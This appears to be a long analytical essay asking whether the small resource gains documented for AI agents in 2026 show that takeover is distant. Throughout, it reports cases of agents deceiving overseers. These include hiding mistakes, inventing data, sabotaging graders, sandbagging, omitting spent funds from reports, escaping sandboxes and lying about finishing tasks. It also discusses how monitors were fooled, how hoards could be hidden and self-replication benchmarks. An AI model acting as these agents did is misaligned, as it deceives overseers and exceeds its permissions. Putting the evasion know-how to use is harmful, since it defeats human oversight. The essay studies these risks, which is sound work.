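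A large theft of money could also become known without anyone connecting it to an AI. Victims of email fraud often do not know who took their money. If an AI agent acting on its own had taken a few million dollars this way, the loss would probably look like ordinary crime. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would not necessarily learn of a large AI gain just because somebody noticed the loss.

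The best test of the selection reply is to search harder for cases. Since July, OpenAI has reviewed billions of runs, and volunteers have searched the web for traces of agents. They have found many more cases, but none that clearly exceeds the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI still described in September as its most severe incident of the kind. If much larger gains were common, searches on this scale should have found one.

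OpenAI's part of the search is unfinished, and OpenAI decides what to publish from it. Cases involving third parties take longer to publish, so the order of publication may also be misleading. The six cases in the September batch mostly involved hidden mistakes and files uploaded to the wrong place, while two of the four in October were critical, and later batches could be worse still.

Suppose each large case of an AI taking resources had an independent 50% chance of becoming public. The chance that three such cases all stayed hidden would be one in eight, so a few hidden cases are quite possible. For twenty cases, the chance would be about one in a million. But if the cases share a reason for staying hidden, such as one company's legal advice or one kind of computer that nobody monitors, the chances are not independent, and twenty could stay hidden almost as easily as three.

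The public record may be missing larger cases, but its incompleteness is not evidence that they exist. The selection reply is still a good reason for premise 1 to state which period and which kind of resource it covers. We can be fairly confident that AI agents were not often stealing large sums of money up to the summer of 2026, but less confident about access, or about anything that happened in the past three months.

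## Whether a capable misaligned AI would hide what it gained

OpenAI's auditors and the volunteers who searched old wikis mostly found agents that had made little effort to avoid detection. The concealment reply is about a capable misaligned AI that would hide its gains from anyone able to stop it. If such an AI would do this, the documented gains would be small whether or not one existed, and premise 4, that a near takeover would already have produced larger visible gains, would fail.

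### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it the treacherous turn. An AI whose aims conflict with its makers' aims behaves well while it is weak, because they would otherwise shut it down or alter it. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer has that reason to behave. Good behaviour early on is therefore poor evidence of good aims. Bostrom added that such an AI might play down its abilities, for instance by deliberately failing some of the harder tests.

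An AI planning a treacherous turn could own nothing, do its job well and wait for people to give it more responsibility. We would learn nothing about that AI by searching for secret wallets and servers, because it would have none. Waiting makes most sense for an AI inside a developer, where other people have already paid for the processors. An AI that has to fund itself must build up resources first, so it would have something to hide.

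Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a concrete version of this problem in his 2022 essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes. Suppose developers notice an AI behaving deceptively, change how they train it, and then catch it deceiving them less often. The AI may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually free of doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used performance-enhancing drugs throughout his career.

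Karnofsky's King Lear problem concerns an AI that behaves well only while people have power over it. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave up the throne. Volkswagen similarly programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company partly by testing cars on the road. The equivalent test for an AI would be to give it a real opportunity to take over, which nobody can do safely.

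It is easier to check what an AI has than what it would do. A rented server uses electricity and somebody pays for it, whatever the AI on it intends. So the argument that a capable misaligned AI would hide the evidence is weaker for resources than for motives.

### What the AI would need

For concealment to explain why we see only small gains, four things must be true of some AI system:

1. It has aims that discovery would frustrate.
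2. It knows or suspects that people are watching.
3. It can plan over long periods, giving up something now for a larger benefit later.
4. It can hide well enough that neither the people watching it nor the people it deals with notice.

The explanation fails if any of these is false. An AI without such aims has no reason to keep a secret store. One that doesn't realise people are watching will leave obvious evidence, as ROME did when its mining set off a cloud firewall. One that cannot plan ahead will use the resources it gains on its current task, and one that hides its resources badly will soon lose them.

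If each condition had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, all four would be true only 24 per cent of the time. But they are probably not independent, because training that makes an AI better at long projects is also likely to make it better at working out who is watching. The conditions may therefore become true at around the same time. The chance that all four are true can be as high as the chance of the least likely one, but no higher. For the models of early 2026, the fourth condition seems the least likely to be true.

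### Can anything count against it?

The main objection to the concealment reply is that the reply seems impossible to test. Someone who accepts it can become more worried if an AI is caught stealing a million dollars, and also if nobody notices any such theft, on the grounds that the AI must be hiding it well.

By the rules of probability, seeing suspicious signs and seeing none can't both make it more likely that an AI is hiding resources. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that some AI is building up a large secret store of resources, and you expect to see suspicious signs 30 per cent of the time if it is and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. Seeing signs should then raise your estimate to 25 per cent, and seeing none should lower it to about 8 per cent. If the AI hides so well that signs are equally likely whether or not there is a store, seeing none shouldn't change your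 estimate. Seeing none should raise it only if you think signs are less likely when there is a store, and in that case seeing signs should lower it.

The possibility that an AI is hiding its gains can normally, at most, make the lack of large visible gains uninformative. That would remove a reason to think takeover is far off without giving any reason to think it is near.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, points out that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Hidden resources are very hard to analyse, and some of the worry about them may come from that difficulty. The worry could still be right, but this is a reason to ask what we should expect to see if the concealment reply is correct.

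The best answer to the objection is that the concealment reply can be tested. The ability to hide should develop unevenly. Developers run many different models on enormous numbers of tasks, and some of those models should start hiding things before they are good at it. We should therefore see clumsy and failed attempts well before successful ones. If AI systems kept getting more capable for years and nobody caught one hiding anything, the concealment reply would be much less plausible.

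This answer doesn't cover the third possibility in Karnofsky's Armstrong example. An AI that can judge its own chances accurately will wait until it can succeed rather than make a clumsy attempt. The prediction therefore applies only to models that are inclined to hide things before they are good at judging whether they can. Developers can also interfere with the test by training a model against every attempt they catch, since the attempts that remain may be the ones they cannot catch.

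### Attempts that people caught

People have caught AI models hiding things, but some of the best-known examples are less clear than they look. The OpenAI model that spent tokens from a stranger's test wallet left the payment out of its final report. In Protos's extracts from its reasoning, the model considers whether it may use the funds, but not whether to tell anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* suggests a milder explanation, that the model had already justified the payment to itself and saw nothing left to explain. People also leave awkward details out of summaries without planning to deceive anyone. The omission fits the prediction that a misaligned AI would hide what it gained, but it is weak evidence of deliberate concealment.

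A case from the development of GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer. The model kept task summaries for itself, and in them it wrote instructions to hide mistakes from users. Martin reports that some of these notes included instructions to invent missing data and to cover up mismatches between versions of its source material. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI said that the model often followed the instructions to hide mistakes. The model was hiding bad work rather than resources it had gained, but its notes carried the deception from one stage of the work to the next, which any long-term concealment would also have to do.

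Varghese notes in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI warned against using its reports to estimate how common such behaviour is. She also writes that OpenAI's agent tried to hide its actions in the Hugging Face attack. If so, it didn't hide them for long, since Hugging Face noticed the attack while it was happening.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes two more deliberate attempts in *Landmark new METR report* (2026). In one, a model facing a hard cryptographic puzzle decided to trick the program that checked its answer, and designed the trick to erase itself afterwards. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity at the time and found patterns associated with strategic manipulation. In the other, a model had obtained the answer key to its test but submitted a worse answer because a perfect score might look suspicious. It had to think about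 what a human would find suspicious, which is closer to the kind of concealment Bostrom had in mind.

Other models have been surprisingly open about breaking rules. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another case the model got past a security scanner and told the user it was doing so. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's account in his newsletter, thezvi, says that models seem to escape largely to let people know they have finished their tasks. He also notes that we wouldn't find out about escapes they made for other reasons. That is true, but the testability objection applies to it, because no case of open rule-breaking could count against it.

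Models have not become steadily more or less honest either. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for the previous model and 10 per cent for the one before that. Being prone to lie about an impossible task is also different from being able to keep a secret, and a model that lies often is quite likely to give itself away.

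### Models that recognise a test

The second condition, that the AI knows people are watching, is already partly met. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model in their tests from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often reasoned about whether they were being tested, and acted covertly less often when they thought they were. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, which is very close to what Karnofsky warned about.

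Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize when one is being tested, weakens any reassurance from tests. It has less effect on evidence from real incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face believed somebody might read their transcripts, and they attacked anyway.

An AI that plans in readable text is much easier to catch than one that doesn't. The OpenAI and Apollo study found that o3's reasoning sometimes used ordinary words in strange ways, which made it harder to follow. If this went much further, people could lose one of their best ways of detecting concealment. METR judged in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that this had not happened yet. The most advanced models still relied on reasoning in natural language for hard tasks, and METR concluded that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally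 trained the reasoning to look readable. Such training might teach a model to leave out whatever its developers would object to.

### How well could the models of early 2026 hide?

METR's work inside the four AI companies is the best evidence on the fourth condition. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

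David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a hostile Claude model. With modest effort, he was able to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But he could plan in private, an advantage that a model would not have. METR says that if the monitors had also read his notes and brainstorming, they would have caught him almost immediately.

The models were also poor at judging how to hide their actions. According to 80,000 Hours, Rein wrote 16 strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring that would work and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart. When agents tried to hide what they had done, they disguised commands in ways that made the commands more noticeable, or gave explanations that proved unconvincing when examined.

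Rein estimated that a deeply misaligned Claude acting inside Anthropic would avoid detection for a few days, or weeks at most. In that time it might set up a computing environment large enough to run about one copy of an existing leading model. To last longer, it would need to make many decisions in a row without a serious mistake, then survive an investigation that checked whether transcripts, cloud records and login details all agreed.

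These results describe models from early 2026, and the July attack is mixed evidence on whether later models hide better. OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board for some time, but they hid poorly once they were inside another company. Rein's estimate of a few weeks also assumes that the company has monitoring and pays attention to it. The estimate could be far too short for a developer that doesn't.

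### Hiding a shortcut and hiding a hoard

In nearly all known cases of concealment, a model cheated or made a mistake, then tried to stop people from noticing before they judged its work. We would expect this from the way models are trained, because whenever a model convinces its developers that it has solved a problem when it hasn't, training strengthens the behaviour that convinced them.

A model that hides a shortcut may only need to get past one review, but a long-term store of resources is much harder to hide because it has to stay hidden after the task ends. If a secret account has a 1 per cent chance of discovery each week, the chance that it lasts a year is 0.99<sup>52</sup>, or about 59 per cent. If the weekly chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the chance of lasting a year falls to 7 per cent. An AI with ten accounts, each with a 1 per cent weekly chance of discovery, would have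 only about a 0.5 per cent chance of keeping all ten for a year. How much the loss of one account mattered would depend on whether it led investigators to the others.

There is no public evidence that any AI system has built up and hidden a long-term store of money or computing power. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them, but it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. AI companies had given METR private information about incidents, so this is better evidence than a search of news stories would be, but it cannot rule out a store that the companies had missed.

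The German wiki is probably the closest known case. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* mentions posts about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. But this was information rather than resources, and the agents kept it on pages that anyone could read. An agent whose memory ends with its session would need a similar arrangement to use hoarded resources, because a later agent would have to know that they existed and how to reach them.

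Nobody has found a hidden AI fortune, perhaps partly because agents have had so little to hide. 80,000 Hours describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 had 5,000 dollars, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. An agent that cannot earn money honestly could still steal it, but this result is evidence against a large secret fortune, even if a capable misaligned AI would hide one.

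The evidence that models hide shortcuts therefore gives limited support to the worry that they would secretly stockpile resources. It shows that models sometimes deceive their supervisors and can sustain a deception over several stages of a task. It doesn't show that any model wants resources for later, because a model that had learned only to make its work look good would leave the same evidence. But extra computing power helps with many tasks, and models often have to finish before their credits run out, which gives them a reason to look for more. A model that learned to do this on every task might eventually start collecting computing power in advance.

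### What a hoard would leave behind

Acquiring resources leaves traces with the people who supply them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in security, investigation and AI for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), and listed 12 kinds of trace that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control. Their list and the cases so far give a rough idea of the traces each resource would leave.

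| Resource | Trace | Who could notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Bills, orders and network traffic | The provider, or whoever pays | Small orders look like ordinary custom |
| A developer's processors | Job records and machines that are busy without a known project | The developer's staff | Some jobs run outside the monitoring |
| Cryptocurrency | A permanent public record of payments | Anyone | The record shows addresses, not owners |
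| Access to accounts | Login records and leaked keys | The owner of the system | Copying a key takes nothing away from the owner |
| Human help | Messages, payments and the helpers' own memories | The helpers and anyone they tell | Helpers may not know they are working for an AI |

Bollinger and colleagues think the best structural place to look is the traffic to companies that run AI models for customers, and their experts had more confidence in this trace than in any other. The most capable models run on a small number of cloud providers, so an agent that rents such a model has to send each step of its reasoning through one of these providers. The providers can see this traffic, but they are not the people currently watching for dangerous AI behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues rate the value of the trace as high but the feasibility of using it as only medium.

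An agent that ran on its own machines would avoid this check. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local computers. But the agent would then need to get hold of the hardware, and the most capable models need the most of it. Instead of a trace in a provider's records, it would leave evidence in purchases, deliveries and an electricity bill. Leaving the cloud would therefore do much more to hide a small agent than one large enough to threaten governments.

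A payment on a public ledger can go unnoticed. The wallet model's payment went onto Sepolia's public record on 26 June, but OpenAI found it only three months later. Nobody was looking, and the payment looked like any other. A ledger is more useful once investigators have a suspect, because they can then check every payment from the same address. An AI that kept stolen cryptocurrency for years would be relying on nobody ever linking it to the address that held the funds.

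Money is also easier to hide before it is spent. An unused wallet gives investigators little to work with, but unspent money also brings the AI no closer to takeover. To buy computing power, the AI would have to deal with sellers, some of whom ask for identification and some of whom flag customers who behave strangely. The concealment reply is therefore strongest for resources that an AI has saved but not yet used.

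Human accomplices can help an AI pass identity checks, but they can also talk, make demands or go to the police. Lance Armstrong's former teammates eventually testified against him, even though several had taken drugs too and had good reasons to stay quiet. An AI that needed thousands of knowing helpers would have to keep all of them loyal or frightened. It could deceive its helpers instead, but each new instruction would give them another chance to notice that something was wrong.

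Nobody has tested these methods against a real hidden AI. Bollinger and colleagues, writing in June before the Hugging Face attack, say they could not validate their approach because nobody had confirmed a real case of loss of control. Among behavioural signs, their experts put most trust in an agent doing far more than its task required or using highly sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. They gave less weight to superhuman speed because it is easy to mimic. Speed did help researchers identify the wiki agents, but those agents were not pretending to be people.

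The most worrying case may be an AI that hides nothing. Bollinger and colleagues describe an AI that an institution installs for ordinary work and that gradually exceeds its intended role. As it proves useful, its operators check its output less carefully, lose track of what it has done and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. Bollinger and colleagues think today's AI systems already have the abilities this requires. The AI's growing influence might be visible in budgets and purchasing records, but the institution would have approved those itself.

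## Whether today's sums predict tomorrow's

The trend reply to premise 4 starts from the fact that developers replace their AI systems within months. Truth Terminal ran on a model from 2024. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency, failed about three quarters of a standard set of command-line tasks, and OpenAI has locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Every documented gain reflects what one system could do in its setting. Large gains could therefore first appear shortly before a takeover, however little earlier models obtained.

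The reply works only if the abilities that bring in resources are growing fast and the resources grow with them. There is good evidence that ability is growing fast, but much less that money or computing power grows with it.

### Agents that copy themselves

Tests of self-replication come closest to measuring resource gains, because an agent needs somewhere to run every new copy. In the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), the best of seven models scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. A model gets credit for a task if any one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of its attempts would score about 52 per cent. This scoring is fair for jobs that an agent can retry unnoticed, but it overstates a model's ability on jobs where one failure sets off an alarm.

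The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing a suitable server and making cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But all of them failed a simulated identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph on a fake ID card, and some tried to draw the card from simple shapes. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others refused to continue once they noticed the environment was simulated.

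The institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. An average like this can rise a long way while models still can't do one essential task. According to the institute, a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate on its own, but one that can might still fail at the whole sequence.

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into a computer, install the necessary software, copy a model across and start it. The success rate rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 in less than a year, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 managed only 33 per cent, so 81 per cent is the best model's result, not a typical one. Claude also cannot access its own files and instead installed a version of the open model Qwen. An escaped Claude using this method would therefore leave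 behind a weaker agent with the same instructions.

A version of Qwen with 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) copied itself in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts. A newer version with only 27 billion succeeded in 33 per cent, running on a single processor. This result suggests that the hardware needed for a given ability is falling, though sceptics are right that capable models need a lot of it.

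In one run, the smaller Qwen moved between computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful move. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator in which Claude produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, or one doubling every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of computers as easy to enter as those in the test. Palisade gave the test machines weak defences and told the agents which ones to attack, and it calls the result an upper limit.

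Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, draws a stronger conclusion. Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes his warning that it may soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself onto thousands of computers. The test doesn't establish that, because an 81 per cent success rate against weak machines doesn't show how often an AI would succeed against well-defended ones. That rate also can't rise much further, so a harder test is needed to show whether progress is continuing at the same speed.

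### Spreading through television boxes

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay in September that an internet takeover was unlikely to happen soon because today's smartest models need massive data centres, and very few computers elsewhere could host them. In October, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic published a study of whether smaller models could spread through cheap household devices.

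*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 connected off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about 55 dollars each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that speed, writing a 500-word page would take about half an hour, and an agent that needed a million tokens to plan and carry out a break-in would take about a month.

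The other experiments tested whether models could set up an AI on different hardware and copy themselves between devices. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a simulated network of eight devices, the open model GLM-5.2 copied itself to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. The other models tested in that network failed almost every time. Saxton adds that the researchers had left a port on the devices open without a login, which makes the results an upper bound.

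No model in the study combined all of this. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could perform the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2 completed it but is far larger than the model on the television boxes. Zhou and Freeman write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", but project that small models could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

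They also expect such a replicator to be slow, doubling in days. Whether it could outgrow a clean-up would depend on how many days. When internet providers quarantined homes infected by Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, they cleared 92 per cent of infections in 14 days. If they removed a constant share of the remaining infections each day, an AI facing the same clean-up would keep growing only if it doubled in less than about 3.8 days. Where nobody notified the customers, the clearance rate was 74 per cent, which raises the threshold to about a week.

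### Simulated theft

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, measured AI agents' ability in dollars. They gave the agents copies of smart contracts that held cryptocurrency and counted how much the agents could steal in simulation. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* dates the results to 1 December 2025.

The main comparison used 34 contracts that real attackers had robbed after March 2025. Over about a year of new models, the share that agents could rob rose from 2 to 56 per cent, and the simulated takings rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the takings doubled roughly every 1.3 months. This is about right, because a 920-fold rise is just under ten doublings, which would take just under 13 months at that rate.

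But two contracts account for 92 per cent of the 4.6 million dollars. Without them, the final total would be about 370,000 dollars. If none of the early 5,000 dollars came from those two contracts, the takings would have doubled about every 1.9 months, which is still extremely fast. The dollar totals also depend partly on luck. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount an attacker could steal depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and hardly at all on how complicated its code was.

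Skill made a difference to the size of the largest theft. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited the same flaw, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking every pool of money the flaw affected. Counting successful attacks would not have shown this difference.

The growth cannot continue at this rate for long. If the takings kept doubling every 1.3 months for two more years, they would reach about 1.7 trillion dollars, far more than people keep in smart contracts. Xiao and colleagues also expect a plateau.

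A more realistic test gave a much smaller sum. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues had agents examine 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. The agents found two flaws, which together would have yielded 3,694 dollars. GPT-5's search cost 3,476 dollars, which would have left a profit of 218 dollars.

The same generation of models could take millions from contracts that somebody had already robbed, but only about enough to cover their own costs from contracts with no known flaw. The large test was much easier because every contract in it was vulnerable. The 218 dollars is the better guide to what an agent could have earned in October 2025 by searching for flaws on its own, though one search through one kind of contract is a small sample.

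### If sums doubled like task lengths

METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic estimates a doubling time of roughly four months.

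Suppose that the largest sum an AI system held grew at one of these rates. The time to reach a target would be

doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ starting sum).

Growing from 1 million to 1 billion dollars is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings.

| Doubling time | What grew at this rate | Time from 1 million to 1 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 months | Simulated takings from smart contracts | 1.1 years |
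| 89 days | Task length since 2024 | 2.4 years |
| 4 months | Task length, by Anthropic's estimate | 3.3 years |
| 7 months | Task length since 2019 | 5.8 years |

The estimate depends more on the doubling rate than on the starting sum. If agents secretly held ten times as much as the public knows, they would be 3.3 doublings closer to the target. They would reach it about ten months sooner at the 89-day rate and just under two years sooner at the seven-month rate. Choosing between those two rates changes the estimate by 3.4 years.

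Slow publication can also make the record out of date. The attack on Hugging Face became public within days, but the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal took 97 days to become public. With a doubling time of 89 days, a case published that late involves systems about one doubling behind the current ones.

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because METR measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, and nobody has shown that the sums AI systems obtain follow the same curve. A model that can do a two-day job instead of a one-day job doesn't necessarily earn twice as much, since its customers can often rent the same model themselves.

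The actual sums don't resemble steady doubling either. The iLands agents' earnings were smaller than Truth Terminal's earlier holdings. It would be hard to justify inferring from this record that AI systems are getting either better or worse at obtaining money. A total can also grow because more agents exist, even if the average agent gets no better at obtaining anything.

### Why sums could jump

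Sums can stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly if a single barrier blocks all further gains. The identity check in RepliBench is an example. An agent that always fails such checks gets nothing from companies that require them, even if it is excellent at renting and running servers. If it later has even a small chance of passing, it may need to succeed only once to get access.

Suppose an agent applied to 75 cloud companies, the number in Sarı's price index, and each ran its own check. If the agent had a 1 per cent chance of passing each check, it would have a 53 per cent chance of getting at least one account, and if it had a 5 per cent chance, that would rise to 98 per cent. Companies may use the same checking service or warn each other about suspicious applicants, which would lower these figures. The AI Security Institute expected models to improve substantially at its own check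 because image generators had got better since it ran the test.

Self-replication has a similar threshold. If each copy of an agent creates an average of 0.9 new copies before somebody removes it, one escaped agent leads on average to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 copies, including itself, before the population dies out. At 0.99 the total is 100. At 1.1 the population can keep growing until it runs out of computers or defenders become more effective. A modest improvement can therefore make an outbreak self-sustaining. Failed outbreaks would tend to get larger as the average approached one, which would give some warning if somebody noticed and counted them.

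Profits can also jump simply because costs fall. The search of 2,849 contracts earned only slightly more than it cost, leaving a profit of 218 dollars. If it had cost 70 per cent less, the profit would have been about 2,650 dollars, twelve times as much, even if the agent found no more flaws. Xiao and colleagues report that the number of tokens Claude models needed for a successful attack fell by about 70 per cent over four generations. When costs are falling this quickly, small profits are poor evidence that large ones are far away.

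### Why sums could lag

Long sequences of steps often fail even when an agent is fairly good at each step. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a replicating agent that finds weaknesses about 80 per cent of the time, exploits them about 53 per cent and then copies itself 88 per cent. These rates multiply to about 37 per cent for a full attack, and the agent had ready-made tools to help with the copying.

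An AI building up resources would face many more steps than this. It would have to get money, hide it, find a seller, pay, install its software and avoid attention, then repeat most of those steps. A ten-step sequence succeeds about 35 per cent of the time if each step is 90 per cent reliable, and about 90 per cent of the time if each step is 99 per cent reliable. Models can therefore improve for a long time without obtaining much, but a late gain in reliability could greatly increase what they obtain.

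Competition would also limit how much a rogue agent could take. Four days after the agents in the smart-contract study found one of the two new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous person rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. A rogue agent looking for easy targets would compete with criminals who can use the same models and with people trying to fix the flaws.

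Defenders have an advantage where the stakes are high. Scanning a contract cost an average of 1.22 dollars, so anyone responsible for a contract holding a million dollars has a strong reason to pay for a scan before launching it. If they do, the most valuable targets should become safe first. Neglected systems would remain exposed. The owner of one flawed contract never replied to the researchers' warning, and the researchers couldn't find a way to contact the owner of the other. Ortutay makes the related point that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to repair their software and build defences.

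People may also be slow to give agents access to valuable resources. An agent cannot divert a company's processors if the company has not connected it to them. This is less reassuring than defence, because companies are under pressure to connect agents to more of their systems, and doing so would put more resources within the agents' reach even if the agents didn't improve.

### A botnet within a year?

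Dario Amodei's warning of an internet-wide botnet is the best-known prediction of a sudden jump. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes how he gets from that rapid progress to the botnet warning. Amodei grants that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable swarm that was just as badly misaligned could have caused a catastrophe.

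His estimate of 6 to 12 months points to a date between about March and September 2027, so events in the autumn of 2026 couldn't refute it, and they didn't confirm it either. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator all had outages that November, some people suspected a superintelligent AI. But IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

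Security experts mostly objected to the scale of the prediction. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies (quoted in Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Sabin also notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had their safety classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous behaviour) turned off for a test of their hacking ability.

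Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, gave Sabin a more specific reason for doubt. He calls an AI botnet's dependence on models to direct it "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because the hijacked devices do the work. If an AI botnet uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model can see what the botnet is doing and cut it off. If it uses an open model, somebody has to pay for the computing.

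Zhou and Freeman's study suggests that an AI could escape that constraint by running its model on the devices it hijacks. But at 0.39 tokens a second, the television boxes would be too slow to direct anything that had to react quickly. An AI could also steal computing time from a data centre, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale. Lee's objection is therefore sound for now, but it depends on small models staying weak and large computers staying well guarded.

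Some of the experts Sabin interviewed were closer to Amodei's view. Rahul Madduluri, who co-founded the security company Doppel, thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. Damage has spread this way before, even without an attacker. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. So Amodei's damage estimate could be roughly right even if most of the internet kept working.

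The evidence of slower progress outside the laboratory is real but only indirectly relevant to his forecast. The 218-dollar profit and the iLands agents' poor sales show that agents that do well on tests often earn little money. But a botnet's operators need access to other people's machines more than income, and gaining access is what the agents of 2026 have done best. Better evidence against the forecast is that most models failed to spread through Zhou and Freeman's simulated devices even with the port left open.

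An AI that slowly copies itself across badly protected household devices looks possible within Amodei's window, but control of the entire internet looks very unlikely. Both judgements would change if somebody repeated the October experiment with the port closed and a small model still got through.

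## How far the record should shift a forecast: a worked calculation

People who find the record reassuring seldom say how much it should shift a forecast. El Louadi (2025) comes closer than most in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argues that an AI catastrophe would first require sustained self-improvement by AI systems and misalignment that nobody can fix, and that nobody had observed either by November 2025. He writes that their absence, sixty years after people first described the danger, "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe". A Bayesian update is a change in belief whose size follows from the rules of probability. El Louadi doesn't calculate the size, which for resource gains could be large or close to zero.

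### What a missing pair of boots is worth

Suppose you come home and wonder whether your flatmate is in. When she is in, her only pair of boots is on the doormat 80 per cent of the time, and when she is out, she is wearing them. You see no boots. This was certain if she was out and had a 20 per cent chance if she was in, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 in favour of "out". If you thought the chances were even before you looked, the odds are now 5 to 1 that she is out, a probability of 83 per cent.

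Now suppose the hall light is broken, so you notice the boots only half the time they are there. If she is in, the chance that you see no boots is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.7, and the probability that she is out falls to 62.5 per cent.

The philosopher Elliott Sober applied this way of measuring evidence to fossils in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), an article about the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. If finding a fossil midway in form between two living species would favour the view that they share an ancestor, failing to find one must favour the view that they don't, though perhaps only very slightly. If searchers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding such a fossil by now, their failure would give a ratio of about 1.001. So the slogan is wrong in principle but often good practical advice.

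The astronomer Arthur Eddington described the extreme case in a story reproduced in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*. A fish scientist casts a net, catches nothing shorter than two inches, and concludes that no sea creature is that short. If the mesh lets through anything under two inches, the catch would look the same whether or not small fish exist. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the scientist has learned nothing about them.

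Victims' alarms and searches of developers' logs are a net of this kind, except that they miss quiet gains rather than small ones. *Eddington Inferences in Science* adds that if a fish trap with a blindly chosen size limit catches fish, there are probably fish beyond the limit too. Nobody set the alarms of 2026 to match the quietest thing agents do, so there are probably some cases quieter than the published ones, though this doesn't show whether any of them are large.

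### The formula and three cases

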